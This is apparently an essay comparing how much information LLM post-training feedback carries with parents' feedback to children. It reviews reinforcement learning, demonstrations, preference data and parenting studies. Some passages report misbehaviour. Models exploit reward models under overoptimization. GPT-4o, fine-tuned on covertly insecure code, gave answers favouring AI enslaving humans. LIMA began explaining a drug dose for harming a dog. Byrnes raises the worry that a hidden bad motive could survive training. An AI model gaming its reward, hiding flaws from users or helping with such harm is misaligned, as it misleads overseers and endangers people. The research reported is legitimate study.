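By this estimate, DeepSeek-R1-Zero received at most about 5.3 million bits from its 5.3 million rewards. The true figure depends on how often the model succeeded, because a right-or-wrong reward carries 1 bit when the model succeeds 50% of the time, 0.47 bit at 10%, and 0.08 bit at 1%. If R1-Zero's success rate on its training questions rose as its AIME score did, from 15.6% to 77.9%, its rewards carried between 0.62 and 1 bit each.

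If reinforcement learning provides so little information, a model should not need many adjustable numbers, or parameters, to store it. Thinking Machines tested this by freezing an 8-billion-parameter model and training only a small add-on with about 3 million parameters. On mathematics problems, this worked as well as training the whole model. Small add-ons fell behind on large sets of demonstrations, as one would expect if each token of a demonstration provides about a bit. The researchers note that reinforcement learning is not always limited to one bit per rollout. An algorithm that also learned to predict what happens in its environment could get more from each rollout.

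Toby Ord draws a more pessimistic conclusion in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025). Ord estimates that each token gives a model about 3 bits of new information during most of pre-training. A reasoning model may write more than 10,000 tokens before it receives one bit of reward, and an agent on a long task may write a million. Pre-training therefore provides between a thousand and a million times as much information for the same amount of computing. MiMo-V2.6's rollouts average over 100,000 tokens, which is between the lengths in Ord's two examples.

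Ord cautions that these figures are upper limits and that a model may learn less in either kind of training. Scores for partial success can raise the limit for a rollout. Bits also differ in value, since whether a solution worked matters more than the wording of a hasty forum comment. Ord's best guess was that reinforcement learning would produce depth in the skills developers train and less breadth elsewhere. If so, millions of rewards for mathematics would do little to make a model more polite.

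The companies rarely publish how long their rollouts are, so some of Ord's inputs are guesses. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) responds to Ord's related argument about the cost of running models trained this way, and says the data on scaling up reinforcement learning is limited.

An experiment by Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (2026) is a better answer to the claim that so few bits cannot teach much. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on school mathematics problems by adjusting only 13 numbers. Training with rewards raised its score from 76% to 91%, while training the same 13 numbers on demonstrations raised it only to 83%. The model attempted each of 7,500 problems four times in each of three passes, so it received about 90,000 rewards. Everything it kept from them fits into 26 bytes, or 208 bits.

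Morris and colleagues attribute the difference to how cleanly each kind of signal separates relevant from irrelevant information. A demonstration combines a correct method with its writer's phrasing, and nothing in it marks which is which, so the model has to absorb both. With rewards, the features that lead to right answers recur in the successful attempts, while the irrelevant ones cancel out. A few relevant bits can therefore be more useful than many bits of mixed relevance.

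### Reasons, demonstrations and principles

A sentence can carry more information than a simple yes or no because the speaker chooses it from an enormous number of possible sentences. Suppose a mother says "no" and adds "the cat doesn't like it when you pull her tail". At one to three bits a word, those ten extra words contain 10 to 30 bits. The reason also applies to cases that haven't come up yet, such as pulling the cat's ears. The mothers Dahl studied often gave such reasons.

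Demonstrations have the same advantage over comparisons. If Llama 2's demonstrations averaged 300 tokens, and each token carried one bit, they contained about 8.3 million bits, or 16 times as much as the comparisons. Even at an average of 50 tokens, they would have contained nearly three times as much. Most of that information was presumably about phrasing, so the demonstrations did not necessarily do more to shape the model's behavior.

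Principles are even shorter and can govern far more behaviour. In *Constitutional AI*, a model used a short list of principles to write 183,000 labels. The list contains perhaps a thousand bits, so the labels cannot contain more information than that about what the researchers wanted, apart from what the model learned from its solved examples and earlier training. InstructGPT's rewards are similarly limited by the contractors' rankings and the reward model's earlier training.

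*Feedback Descent* (2025) points out that a plain comparison also discards the reason one answer is better, which annotators could easily supply. Two experiments suggest that models can use such reasons. In *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a large model critique a smaller model's answers during training, then tested the smaller model without critiques. On logic puzzles about people who always lie or always tell the truth, the smaller model scored 6% before training, 37% after training on rewards alone, and 80 to 88% after training with methods that used the critiques. The critiques helped much less on a set of mathematics problems, with scores of 55 to 57% compared with 53% for rewards alone.

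Song and colleagues also replaced the critiques with a sentence stating only whether the answer was correct. The results were generally worse, so the content of the critiques mattered. But when they let the model read a critique and try again, and rewarded both attempts in the ordinary way, its first attempts at the logic puzzles were no better than after training on rewards alone. They improved when the model was trained to predict the critique or to give the corrected answer straight away. Similarly, a parent may explain a rule to a child at length and see no change the next day.

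*Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (Ye and Benton, 2026) tested training a reward model on written assessments. A stronger language model stood in for a human expert and judged a writing model's short stories and research plans. When the reward model learned to reproduce the expert's full assessments, the writing model reached the same level as it did with direct expert scoring, but with 3 to 10 times fewer expert judgments. The writing model found ways to exploit the reward model sooner when the reward model had learned only the expert's scores.

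### The limits of perfect comparisons

Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025) prove in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* that collecting more comparisons cannot always make up for how little information each one contains, even when the comparisons are unlimited and free of errors.

One theoretical argument treats a pre-trained model as a fixed set of strategies for answering, and post-training as learning which strategy to use for which prompt. In this setup, developers can ask a labeler to compare the answers from any two strategies on any prompt, as many times as they like. The labeler always picks the more useful answer but never states how much more useful it is.

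An example adapted from theirs shows why that matters. Suppose a model cannot tell three prompts apart and has to use one strategy for all of them. The table gives the usefulness of each answer out of 10.

| Strategy | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick | 10 | 10 | 0 | 20 |
| Unusual | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Careful | 9 | 9 | 9 | 27 |

The careful strategy is best overall, although it ranks first on no prompt. Standard training on comparisons works like an election in which a strategy earns two points for each prompt where it ranks first and one for each where it ranks second. The quick strategy gets four points, the careful one three and the unusual one two, so the model learns the quick strategy.

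A better algorithm would not help, because the comparisons do not show how much the careful answers are worth. If those answers were worth only 1 each, every comparison would come out the same, but the quick strategy would become the right choice.

Zhao and colleagues show that the problem is general. For any pre-trained model and any method of learning from comparisons, there is some goal on which the trained model does worse than the best available model by a factor that grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of strategies. With 100 times as many strategies, the lower bound on that factor is ten times as large. The proof assumes that there are many more possible prompts than strategies, and more prompts than the model can tell apart internally. It also assumes that post-training only changes which of the model's existing strategies is used for each prompt.

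This worst-case result guarantees that a bad goal exists, but it doesn't show whether the goals developers care about are like that. Zhao and colleagues accept that comparisons have worked well for safety and for following instructions. They think reasoning is more vulnerable, because the careful strategy of checking and correcting one's work looks like wasted effort whenever the first attempt was right. To test this, they found two correct answers to each of 50 questions, one with backtracking and one without, and had Gemini 2.0 Pro choose between them. It chose the direct answer in a large majority of cases. People might choose differently, but a busy annotator could plausibly do the same.

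Mistakes in comparisons can, oddly, provide information that perfect comparisons don't. The Bradley-Terry formula assumes that people disagree more often when two answers are close in quality, so the rate of disagreement shows how large the difference is. Developers can recover this difference if they know exactly how disagreement depends on quality. But they can rarely check this, and the researchers prove that the shortfall returns under a slightly different formula.

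A more dependable remedy is to collect a few numerical scores as well. These scores keep the shortfall within a fixed factor, and the number needed grows only with the square of the logarithm of the number of strategies. A mother's firmness and the strength of an annotator's preference are something like these scores.

### Moral rules from a few examples

Some philosophers argue that children know more about right and wrong than anyone could have taught them. In *Moral Competence*, Dwyer (1999) noted that young children distinguish moral rules, such as not hitting, from conventions, such as not eating with their fingers. Parents seldom explain the difference, and they scold children for breaking both. In *Universal moral grammar*, Mikhail (2007) added that children of three or four already use a person's intention to distinguish two acts with the same result. Older children and adults make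 finer distinctions that they cannot justify. Both philosophers concluded, as nativists about grammar do, that the feedback is too poor to explain what children know and that much of this knowledge must be inborn.

The feedback is probably richer than this argument assumes. At the rate Dahl observed, a child would experience thousands of interventions over harm to others by the age of three, and the mothers responded differently to harm than to mess. Still, even a few thousand interventions don't give the child an explicit rule, and each one is consistent with many rules.

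Nichols, Kumar and colleagues (2016), in *Rational Learners and Moral Rules*, reply that a sensible learner can infer a rule from surprisingly few examples. Suppose a girl's parents have a rule about toys on the stairs. It might forbid putting toys there, or it might also forbid leaving toys there that somebody else dropped. Suppose that there are as many ways of leaving as of putting, so that the broader rule covers twice as many offences. If the broader rule were in force, about half the scoldings would be for leaving toys. If she has heard five scoldings and all were for putting them there, the chance of that under the broader rule is

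(1/2)⁵ = 1/32

Under the narrower rule the chance is 1, so if she initially thought the two rules equally likely, the odds are now 32 to 1 that the rule covers only putting. She could infer this without anyone telling her that leaving toys was allowed. By comparison, Marcus's child needed 85 repetitions of a sentence. Nichols and colleagues found that adults who saw a few violations of an unfamiliar rule drew similar conclusions about its scope.

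The calculation assumes that scoldings are a fair sample of offences. But parents may notice a child putting a toy on the stairs more easily than they notice her walking past one already there, and if so, she will draw the wrong conclusion. The child must also have both versions of the rule in mind, which requires a concept of the difference between doing something and letting it happen. A nativist can reply that such concepts are the inborn part. Nichols and colleagues therefore answer the claim that the rules themselves must be inborn well, but they assume a learner who already has some concepts.

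### Whether parents' feedback lasts

A more radical objection is that parents' feedback has little lasting effect. In *The Nurture Assumption*, Harris (1998) argued that children learn how to behave at home separately from how to behave elsewhere. In her view, they learn how to behave elsewhere mainly from other children, and this is the behavior they carry into adulthood. For example, the children of immigrants usually end up with their friends' accent.

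Much of Harris's evidence came from behavioural genetics, which compares relatives to estimate why people differ. Identical twins share all their genes, while fraternal twins share on average half of those that vary between people. If r_i and r_f are the correlations between identical and fraternal twins on some trait, the simplest estimates are

share of differences due to genes = 2(r_i − r_f)

share due to growing up in the same family = 2r_f − r_i

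If identical twins correlate at 0.5 and fraternal twins at 0.25, which is roughly typical for adult personality, genes account for half of the differences between people and the shared family for none. Polderman and colleagues (2015) combined fifty years of twin studies, covering 17,804 traits of body and mind, and found averages of 49% for genes and 17% for the shared family. Rhee and Waldman (2002) reviewed 51 twin and adoption studies of antisocial behaviour, which is closer to conduct, and estimated 41% for genes and 16% for the shared family.

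These figures describe differences between people, so they cannot show that feedback is unnecessary. If every parent in a study stops their child from hitting others, that feedback could be essential and still explain none of the differences between the children. The share attributed to the shared environment also excludes anything parents do differently with each child. Part of the share attributed to genes may work through parents, since a quarrelsome child gets scolded more than a placid one.

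Collins, Maccoby and colleagues (2000) made several of these points in *Contemporary Research on Parenting*. They also cited experiments in which researchers taught parents to discipline their children differently and the children's behaviour improved. These experiments are the most direct reply to Harris, although improvement over months or a few years doesn't show that the effect lasts into adulthood.

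Twin studies are fairly strong evidence that ordinary variation in parenting has little effect on adult personality. A child who receives 180,000 interventions may therefore turn out much like one who receives 45,000, provided both receive enough. Twin studies are poor evidence about a child who receives none, and they do not explain how a child learns local manners.

### Pre-training as prior knowledge

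A model has no genes, but it has already learned from pre-training how people reason, apologise, flatter and refuse, so post-training feedback can work by making some of these habits more common. Choosing one of a thousand characters that the model can already imitate takes only about ten bits, far fewer than it would take to describe an unfamiliar one.

Several results are consistent with this view. Morris and colleagues could hardly have taught mathematics with 208 bits to a model that knew none. They found that larger models needed smaller changes, and that Qwen models needed smaller changes than Llama models, possibly because Qwen's pre-training text included similar problems. Zhao and colleagues cite work in which reinforcement learning on a single problem was effective. Researchers at Meta and elsewhere trained LIMA, another well-known example, on only 1,000 demonstrations.

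How much a model can learn from a reward also depends on what it already knows. A model that solves one problem in a hundred gets less than 0.1 bits of information from an average attempt. Better pre-training raises that success rate, which makes later rewards more informative. This helps explain how InstructGPT could change so much after only 33,207 rankings.

Pre-training is only partly comparable to inborn knowledge, because the text records what people have said and done and so resembles a child's culture as much as her genes. The text also includes many examples of cruelty and deceit, described well enough for a model to imitate. Pre-training therefore gives a model some bad habits along with good ones, and developers have to select among them with whatever feedback is available.

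### Belrose and Pope against Byrnes

Belrose and Pope, in *AI is easy to control* (2023), used parenting as a reason for optimism about AI. They argued that parents cannot see or edit a child's brain, so they must rely on "crude and error-prone tools" such as role models, and rewards and punishments suited to the child's evolved drives. These tools are unreliable, and children sometimes rebel, but most people still absorb the values of their culture and treat others reasonably well.

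Developers have far better tools than parents. They can read every number inside a model, control everything it sees during training, adjust it directly towards the behaviour they want, and reset it to repeat an experiment exactly. Belrose and Pope wrote that "when it comes to AIs, we are the innate reward system." They argue that since parents usually raise decent adults with poor tools, developers should produce decent machines with much better ones. They put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1%.

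Steven Byrnes, who studies how AI might be built to learn as a brain does, thinks this gives parents credit that belongs to evolution. *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose* (2023) separates two explanations that Pope and Belrose's essay does not distinguish. One is that parents and society gradually shape children into kind adults with rewards and punishments. The other is that children have evolved drives that make them want to be kind, fit in and copy the people they admire. Byrnes leans towards the second, and finds crediting parents with a child's kindness almost as absurd as crediting them with the child's four-chambered heart.

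Byrnes accepts that parents can do terrible damage through neglect, isolation or lead poisoning. The comparison with a heart is still too strong, because manners and morals, unlike hearts, vary between cultures, and children learn the local ones. But a drive to fit in would also explain this, since a child who wants to belong will look for the rules and needs only a little help to find them. On this view, the 180,000 interventions work as well as they do because the child wants her parents' approval.

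Byrnes also argues that human feedback does not give a model anything equivalent to these drives. A reward model approximates adults' preferences, which come from both their drives and a lifetime of experience. In Byrnes's example, it may capture an adult's sense of humour without containing anything like the brain mechanism that makes people laugh. In a later post, *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa*, Byrnes calls part of this inborn equipment "Approval Reward". Another, *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, describes writing code that would lead to good social motives as an unsolved problem.

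Belrose and Pope could answer that a model does not need such drives. Praise changes a child only if she cares about it, but a training algorithm adjusts a model's parameters whether or not the model cares. This is an advantage, and Byrnes concedes that many of their optimistic claims seem plausible for AI trained as language models were in 2023. But he expects the most powerful systems to learn more as brains do, by continuing to change as they think and act. People can keep a secret wish for years without their brains erasing it, so Byrnes doubts that training would reliably remove a hidden bad motive from such a system.

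The disagreement also matters for language models. In Byrnes's account, people copy others because they want to, while a pre-trained model imitates human text without wanting anything. Such a model could learn human standards from that text with very little feedback. But if it has nothing like a child's wish for approval, it may lose those standards when later training rewards it for breaking them.

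## Experiments that change the amount or kind of feedback

Researchers can train one copy of a language model on 1,000 examples and another on 16,000, then compare the two. Families are much harder to experiment on, so most studies of children change how parents respond for a session or two and measure what the child does next. In both fields, the type of feedback has often mattered more than the amount.

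### A thousand demonstrations

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a pre-trained model with 65 billion parameters on exactly 1,000 demonstrations, without comparisons or rewards. They took 750 of these from websites, mostly answers on Stack Exchange and how-to articles on wikiHow, and wrote 200 themselves. The other 50 came from an existing collection of language tasks. The version they kept had gone through the set between five and ten times, so it received 5,000 to 10,000 demonstrations, counting repeats.

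Crowdworkers compared LIMA's answers to 300 new prompts with those of other models available in April 2023. They judged LIMA's answer at least as good as GPT-4's 43% of the time. The figure was 65% against DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with human feedback. LIMA also tended to beat a model of the same size trained on 52,000 demonstrations.

In further tests on a smaller model, Zhou and colleagues varied the number, quality and variety of demonstrations separately. ChatGPT graded the model's answers for helpfulness on a scale from 1 to 6. Increasing the number of demonstrations up to sixteenfold did not improve the grade. With 2,000 demonstrations, training on well-written answers instead of unfiltered ones raised it by half a point. Varied questions from Stack Exchange also worked better than the same number of how-to articles, although the two sources differ in other ways too.

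An even smaller addition, 30 example dialogues, improved LIMA's conversations. Each of its 1,000 original demonstrations had only one turn, and in ten test conversations the model failed on 15 of 42 turns. After the researchers added the dialogues and trained it again, it failed on 1 of 46, and the share of excellent replies rose from 45% to 76%. Ten conversations is a small test, but a change that large is unlikely to be due to chance.

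Only 13 of the demonstrations dealt with harmful requests. In each, the answer refused all or part of the request and explained why. LIMA then answered 24 of 30 sensitive test prompts safely, but only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent. It did worst when that intent was implicit. In one such prompt, a user wanted to slip something into the food of a neighbour's barking dog, and LIMA recommended a drug and began to explain the dose. The researchers didn't train a comparison model without the 13 demonstrations, so some of the safe answers may have come from pre-training alone.

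### Manner and skill

Zhou and colleagues explained their results with the "superficial alignment hypothesis", the idea that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pre-training, and post-training teaches it which style and format to use with people. If so, a few demonstrations should be enough and more should add little.

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, found that this was true of style but not of skill. They trained models on increasing numbers of demonstrations, from 100 up to 10,000, for tasks such as mathematics, coding and questions that take several steps to answer. Accuracy rose with the number of demonstrations, D, roughly as a power law:

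accuracy ∝ D^(1/b)

The value of b depends on the model and the task. If b were 4, doubling the demonstrations would multiply accuracy by 2^(1/4), or about 1.19, whether from 100 to 200 or from 5,000 to 10,000. Accuracy never levels off under this formula, but each further increase by that factor takes twice as many added demonstrations as the one before. The formula must eventually fail, since accuracy can't pass 100%.

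The first 100 demonstrations removed most of the models' formatting errors, while reasoning errors kept falling with further demonstrations.

They also trained one copy of a small Llama 3 model on LIMA's 1,000 demonstrations and another on 1,000 solved mathematics problems. On new problems, the LIMA copy got 14.7% right and the mathematics copy 46.5%. But when GPT-4o compared their answers, it chose the LIMA copy's 84% of the time and the mathematics copy's less than 1% of the time. Its choices evidently favored the style of a helpful assistant even when the answer was wrong. This casts some doubt on LIMA's results, which also came from preferences. However, most of LIMA's test prompts asked for things such as advice or a story, where style is a large part of what people want.

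The two studies are compatible if a model needs few demonstrations to learn manner and many to learn skill. Good conduct seems to require both. LIMA learned from 13 examples how to refuse a request, which is largely a matter of manner, but it often failed to recognize harmful requests. Recognizing them takes judgment, which may require far more than 13 demonstrations.

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, tried to make the dispute precise by measuring how much information a model needs from outside to do a task. They define the complexity of a task T, for a model with parameters θ, as the length of the shortest program that uses the model to reach a chosen score δ:

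C(T_δ | θ) = min { length(P) : score of P with access to θ ≥ δ }

The program can contain demonstrations, changes to the model's parameters or a clever prompt, so the definition gives a single measure for all three methods. Nobody can compute the shortest program, but the length of any program that works is an upper limit on the minimum. A program of 151 kilobytes, about the size of one photograph, was enough for strong performance on some tasks in mathematics, translation and following instructions. Morris and colleagues' changes took up only 26 bytes, which suggests that the true minimum can be far lower.

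Reaching a pre-trained model's best performance took much longer programs, from megabytes to gigabytes in size. After post-training, a much shorter program reached the same level. Pre-training therefore supplied most of the ability, as Zhou and colleagues thought, but post-training made it much easier to reach. Program length measures information, though, and a developer can use many demonstrations or rewards to find a short program.

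### More comparisons for a reward model

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) tested how the number of comparisons affects a reward model in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels would have been too expensive, so they used a large reward model to label 100,000 comparisons, then trained smaller reward models on different amounts of that data. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the smaller models did little better than chance. Above that number, they all improved with more data, and the larger ones improved faster.

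The threshold of 2,000 probably depends on the task. Christiano and colleagues taught a simulated robot to do backflips with 900 comparisons, but a reward model for language has to score a much wider range of behaviour.

Because the "person" was a program, the researchers could also check how good any answer really was by its standard. They had a language model write many answers to each prompt and let a trained reward model choose the best. As they increased the number of answers to choose from, the true score followed

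true score = d(α − βd)

where d measures how far the chosen answers have moved from what the model would usually write. The constants α and β depend on the reward model, with a larger β meaning that its mistakes do more damage. The true score rises until d reaches α/(2β) and then falls, although the reward model's own score keeps rising. Training the reward model on more comparisons gave higher true scores and a smaller fall. More human judgments therefore let developers train a model harder before it starts exploiting the reward model.

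This experiment isolates the effect of quantity because the researchers could change the number of comparisons and keep everything else the same. But their simulated person applied one consistent standard, while real annotators make mistakes and disagree, so training on human labels may well take more than 2,000 comparisons to get started.

*WorldPM* (2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team, used a much larger set of real human choices. The researchers collected about 15 million preferences from public forums and trained models with between 1.5 billion and 72 billion parameters to predict them. The effect of more data depended on what they tested:

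- Models got steadily better at spotting answers with deceptive features as both the data and the models grew.
- On questions of fact with definite answers, improvement appeared only in the larger models.
- On tests based on the subjective preferences of a few people or AI judges, there was no trend.

The missing trend makes sense if tastes differ. Another million votes from strangers adds little information about what a particular group of annotators likes, just as a child can't tell what her own parents allow from what most parents allow. Training on the forum data did help when the researchers then trained on smaller sets of human preferences (7,000 to 800,000 samples), with many gains above 5%. But a large number of labels does not always help. The Skywork team found no improvement from 12 million unsorted pairs.

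Whether more labels would improve a model's behaviour probably depends on the kind of behaviour. People largely agree that an assistant should not invent a source, so more labels should help it recognise invented ones. More labels may help less with how blunt it should be, because people agree much less about that.

### Six thousand examples of insecure code

A small amount of narrow training can also make a model's behavior worse. Betley and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, trained GPT-4o on 6,000 demonstrations in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant provides insecure code without disclosing the flaw. The demonstrations contained nothing about ethics or any other topic outside programming.

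The researchers then asked the model questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight questions they had selected, about 20% of its answers were harmful or hostile to people, including some in favour of AI enslaving humans. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. On a wider set of questions they had fixed in advance, the model's rate was about 6%.

The most informative comparison kept the same insecure code but changed the request, so that the user explained the code was for a class on computer security. Training on this version produced almost no bad behaviour elsewhere. The number of demonstrations and the answers were the same, so the difference must have come from what the answers implied about the assistant. Providing flawed code is helpful when a user asks for it for a lesson, but it is bad behaviour when the assistant adds the flaw without telling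 the user.

Betley and colleagues trained some models on 6,000 different examples once each and others on 500 examples twelve times each, so all of them received 6,000 demonstrations. The models trained on 500 examples behaved better afterwards than those trained on 6,000. In this experiment, the number of different examples predicted the change in behavior better than the total number of demonstrations.

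Six thousand is half the number of interventions over harm to others that a child would receive between the ages of one and five at the rate Dahl observed. It is also far less than the amount of feedback used to make GPT-4o behave well. This fits the idea that post-training selects among characters a model has already learned to imitate, because a few thousand consistent hints may be enough to select a different one. A young child has learned far fewer characters she could switch between, so there is little reason to expect her behavior to change as suddenly.

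### Praise, reprimands and time-out

Experiments with parents mostly test whether a type of response works at all. *Parenting behaviors that shape child compliance* (Leijten, Gardner and colleagues, 2018) combined 19 randomised experiments, most with children aged three to eight. In each, researchers told some parents to respond in a particular way when their child obeyed or disobeyed, then measured how often the children obeyed.

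The table combines results from observers' counts and parents' reports. The effect size, Cohen's d, is the difference between the average child with the response and the average child without it, divided by how much children within a group typically vary (the standard deviation). By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 moderate and 0.8 large.

| Parent's response | Effect size (d) | 95% confidence interval | Studies |
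|---|---|---|---|
| Time-out after disobedience | 1.57 | 0.84 to 2.29 | 7 |
| Ignoring the child after disobedience | 0.88 | 0.04 to 1.72 | 4 |
| Verbal reprimand after disobedience | 0.72 | 0.26 to 1.19 | 3 |
| Praise for obedience | 0.20 | −1.18 to 1.59 | 7 |

If compliance follows a bell curve, an effect of 0.72 means the average child who received reprimands was more obedient than about 76% of the children who did not. For time-out, the figure is about 94%.

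Counting feedback can miss the effect of ignoring. The parents said and did nothing for a few minutes, so an observer logging prohibitions and praise would have recorded no signal, yet the children became more obedient. Time-out, which sends the child to another room or another part of the same one, also works partly by withdrawing attention. Leijten and colleagues suggest that both responses make children want to reconnect with the parent. If that is right, the effect of ignoring depends on the attention that the child normally receives.

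The evidence on reprimands is weaker than it looks in the table. It comes from three studies, and the effect was clear only when observers' counts and parents' reports were combined. No study of reprimands in the review had more than 68 children. The confidence interval for praise runs from a large harmful effect to a very large helpful one, so the experiments barely narrow down the effect of praise on obedience.

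These experiments also provide little evidence about the amount of feedback. They compare parents who gave a response with parents who did not, and none compares, for example, five reprimands an hour with ten. Most lasted one session, about two thirds took place in a laboratory, and none followed the children for more than several weeks. They measured obedience, but a child may obey to avoid a time-out without accepting the rule. Leijten and colleagues point out that physical punishment can produce immediate obedience and still be associated with worse behaviour in the long run.

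Praise may look ineffective on average because it affects children in opposite ways. In *Parental praise and children's exploration*, 202 children aged 8 to 12 tried 60 times to copy a line in virtual reality without seeing what they had drawn. After each attempt, the software told them whether they had succeeded. Halfway through, a parent said "You did well!", "You did *incredibly* well!" or nothing about how they had done. The researchers then measured how much children varied their movements after a failure, as a sign that they were exploring new ways to succeed.

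Children with lower self-esteem explored more after the modest praise than after none, and children with higher self-esteem explored less. The stronger, inflated praise did not encourage exploration in children with lower self-esteem. The effects were small, but they came from a single sentence in a task that also gave each child 60 automatic signals of success or failure. Modest and inflated praise would count the same in a tally of praise, and about a quarter of all praise is inflated.

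### Ten seconds after a parent speaks

Researchers can also follow ordinary conversation closely enough to see what happens just after a parent praises or criticises a child. In *Antecedents and Consequences of Child Externalizing Problems*, Somers, Stiles and colleagues (2023) filmed 140 children aged six to ten with a parent in a laboratory. The families spent ten minutes on child-led play, ten on parent-led play and five on tidying up. Coders marked whether the parent praised or criticised the child in each ten-second interval, and also noted whether the child did what the parent asked.

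When the parent led the play, a child's chance of not complying was usually 10.85%, but it was 7.57% in the interval after praise, or about one fewer failure to comply for every 30 requests. Praise made no clear difference when the child led the play or during tidying up. After criticism, noncompliance fell from 11.48% to 9.22% when the child led the play, but showed no clear change on average in the other two tasks.

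This study was observational, so the parents decided when to praise. They may have praised children who were already settling down, although the researchers controlled for what the child had done in the previous interval. Parents were also less likely to praise after a child failed to comply (4.27%, down from 5.47%), so praise and behavior may influence each other. With three tasks and several possible effects in each, one or two of the differences could be due to chance.

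In the same film, parents praised the child in 4.9% of intervals when the child led the play and 6.5% when the parent led. At 360 intervals an hour, that is about 17 and 23 times an hour, somewhat above the 5 to 15 estimated from home observations. These rates are probably too high for an ordinary hour at home, because parents in the laboratory were giving the child their full attention and 65 of the 140 children had attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD).

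A few trials have increased how much parents respond to a child at home. *Parents should keep talking to boost infant language development*, from ACAMH, a professional association for child mental health, describes a randomised trial with 142 infants aged 11 months. Some parents watched a video about talking to infants about whatever the infants are looking at, then practised this for 15 minutes a day for a month, a total of only about seven and a half hours. More talk of this kind led to a wider vocabulary later in infancy. The parents were responding to the infant's attention, not judging her behaviour, so the trial is better evidence for responsive talk than for correction or praise.

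### Training small models on parents' replies

Researchers cannot withhold parents' replies from a group of children for years to see how it affects their grammar. In *Learning Grammar from Caregiver Feedback*, Fourtassi (2026) notes that animals can stand in for children in research on memory or perception but not on grammar, and uses small language models instead.

*Modeling Children's Grammar Learning via Caregiver Feedback in Natural Conversations*, by Nikolaus and Fourtassi (2026), tested one type of reply, the clarification request. In Fourtassi's example, a child says "Need some milk", her parent says "Hm?" and she tries again with "I need some milk". Nikolaus and Fourtassi trained a reward model to predict which sentences parents would query, then used it to train language models that had already learned from speech to children. The models then produced more grammatical sentences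 but did no better on standard tests of grammar.

In *Which Forms of Caregiver Feedback Support Grammar Learning?*, Liu, Schweitzer and Fourtassi (2026) compared several types of adult reply. They trained small models on 100,000, 1 million or 10 million words that adults had said to children in the CHILDES archive, and used software to label the adults' replies to children in the same archive. For each type of reply, they trained a reward model to predict from a child's sentence how strongly an adult would respond in that way. They then used these reward models in ordinary reinforcement learning.

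One type of reply reuses the structure of the child's sentence with different words. The software measured this by listing the pairs of neighbouring parts of speech in each sentence and dividing the number of shared pairs by the length of the longer list. If a child says "I eat soup" and her father says "You like bread too", both sentences contain a pronoun followed by a verb and a verb followed by a noun. The father's sentence also has a noun followed by an adverb, so the score is 2/3.

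The table shows how each reward changed the chance that a sentence was grammatical, in percentage points, compared with the same model before reinforcement learning.

| What the reward favoured | After 1 million words | After 10 million words |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences whose structure adults reuse | +7.7 | +6.0 |
| Sentences that adults do not query | +5.0 | +3.1 |
| Sentences that adults acknowledge ("okay") | +1.7 (not significant) | +1.7 (not significant) |
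| Sentences that get a warm reply | −3.8 | −3.1 |
| Sentences that get a reply close in meaning | −9.2 | −6.1 |

Structure probably helped most because adults speak grammatically and can reuse a child's structure more easily when it is correct. Marcus had called a similar pattern in exact repetitions a possible artefact, but the parents' reasons make no difference to a learner as long as such replies follow correct sentences more often than incorrect ones.

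Brown and Hanlon found that parents approve of what is true and hardly consider grammar, so it is unsurprising that warmth did not help. Warmth did make the models' sentences longer, which could be useful to a child in other ways.

The harm from replies close in meaning is more surprising, because they include reformulations, which seem to be among the best corrections children get. Liu and colleagues suggest that reformulations cause the harm. A mother's "yes, he went home" means the same as her child's "he goed home", so the software gives the child's mistake a high score. The model receives only this score, as a reward, and not the mother's correct verb. A child can hear "went", so we can learn little from this result about whether reformulations help her.

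The models also received far more feedback than a child would. Training lasted up to 6,000 steps, with 1,024 sentences rewarded in each. That is up to about 6.1 million rewards, more than DeepSeek-R1-Zero received. A child who said a sentence every ten seconds for 12 hours a day, and got a reply to every one, would need nearly four years to get that many. Parents' replies contain usable information about grammar, but a child may not hear enough of them to learn it in the same way. The researchers did not test how much the models would have learned from a tenth or a hundredth as many rewards.

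The experiments also varied how much language the models were trained on before receiving feedback. After only 100,000 words, the models often produced strings that were not words, and the effects of feedback differed widely from run to run. The effects became consistent at a million words, which suggests that a model must learn some language before feedback can work reliably. A million words is about a month of talk in one of Frank's most talkative homes and ten months in one of the quietest.

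None of the rewards based on real replies reliably raised scores on BLiMP or Zorro, two tests that use pairs of correct and incorrect sentences. The models may have learned to stick to safe patterns. After training on structure, their grammatical sentences included "he is a turtle" and "i am a monkey". A model can raise its average by producing more sentences like these without learning a new rule. A reward specifically for grammar did raise the scores, but the researchers had trained its reward model on sentences from the same two tests.

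The tests could also be measuring the wrong mistakes. Fourtassi reports that at least 40% of the errors in children's ungrammatical sentences involve leaving out a required element, such as the "I" in "Need some milk". BLiMP and Zorro mostly test other errors, such as "the dog in the park are jumping", so a model could learn to stop dropping subjects without scoring much higher.
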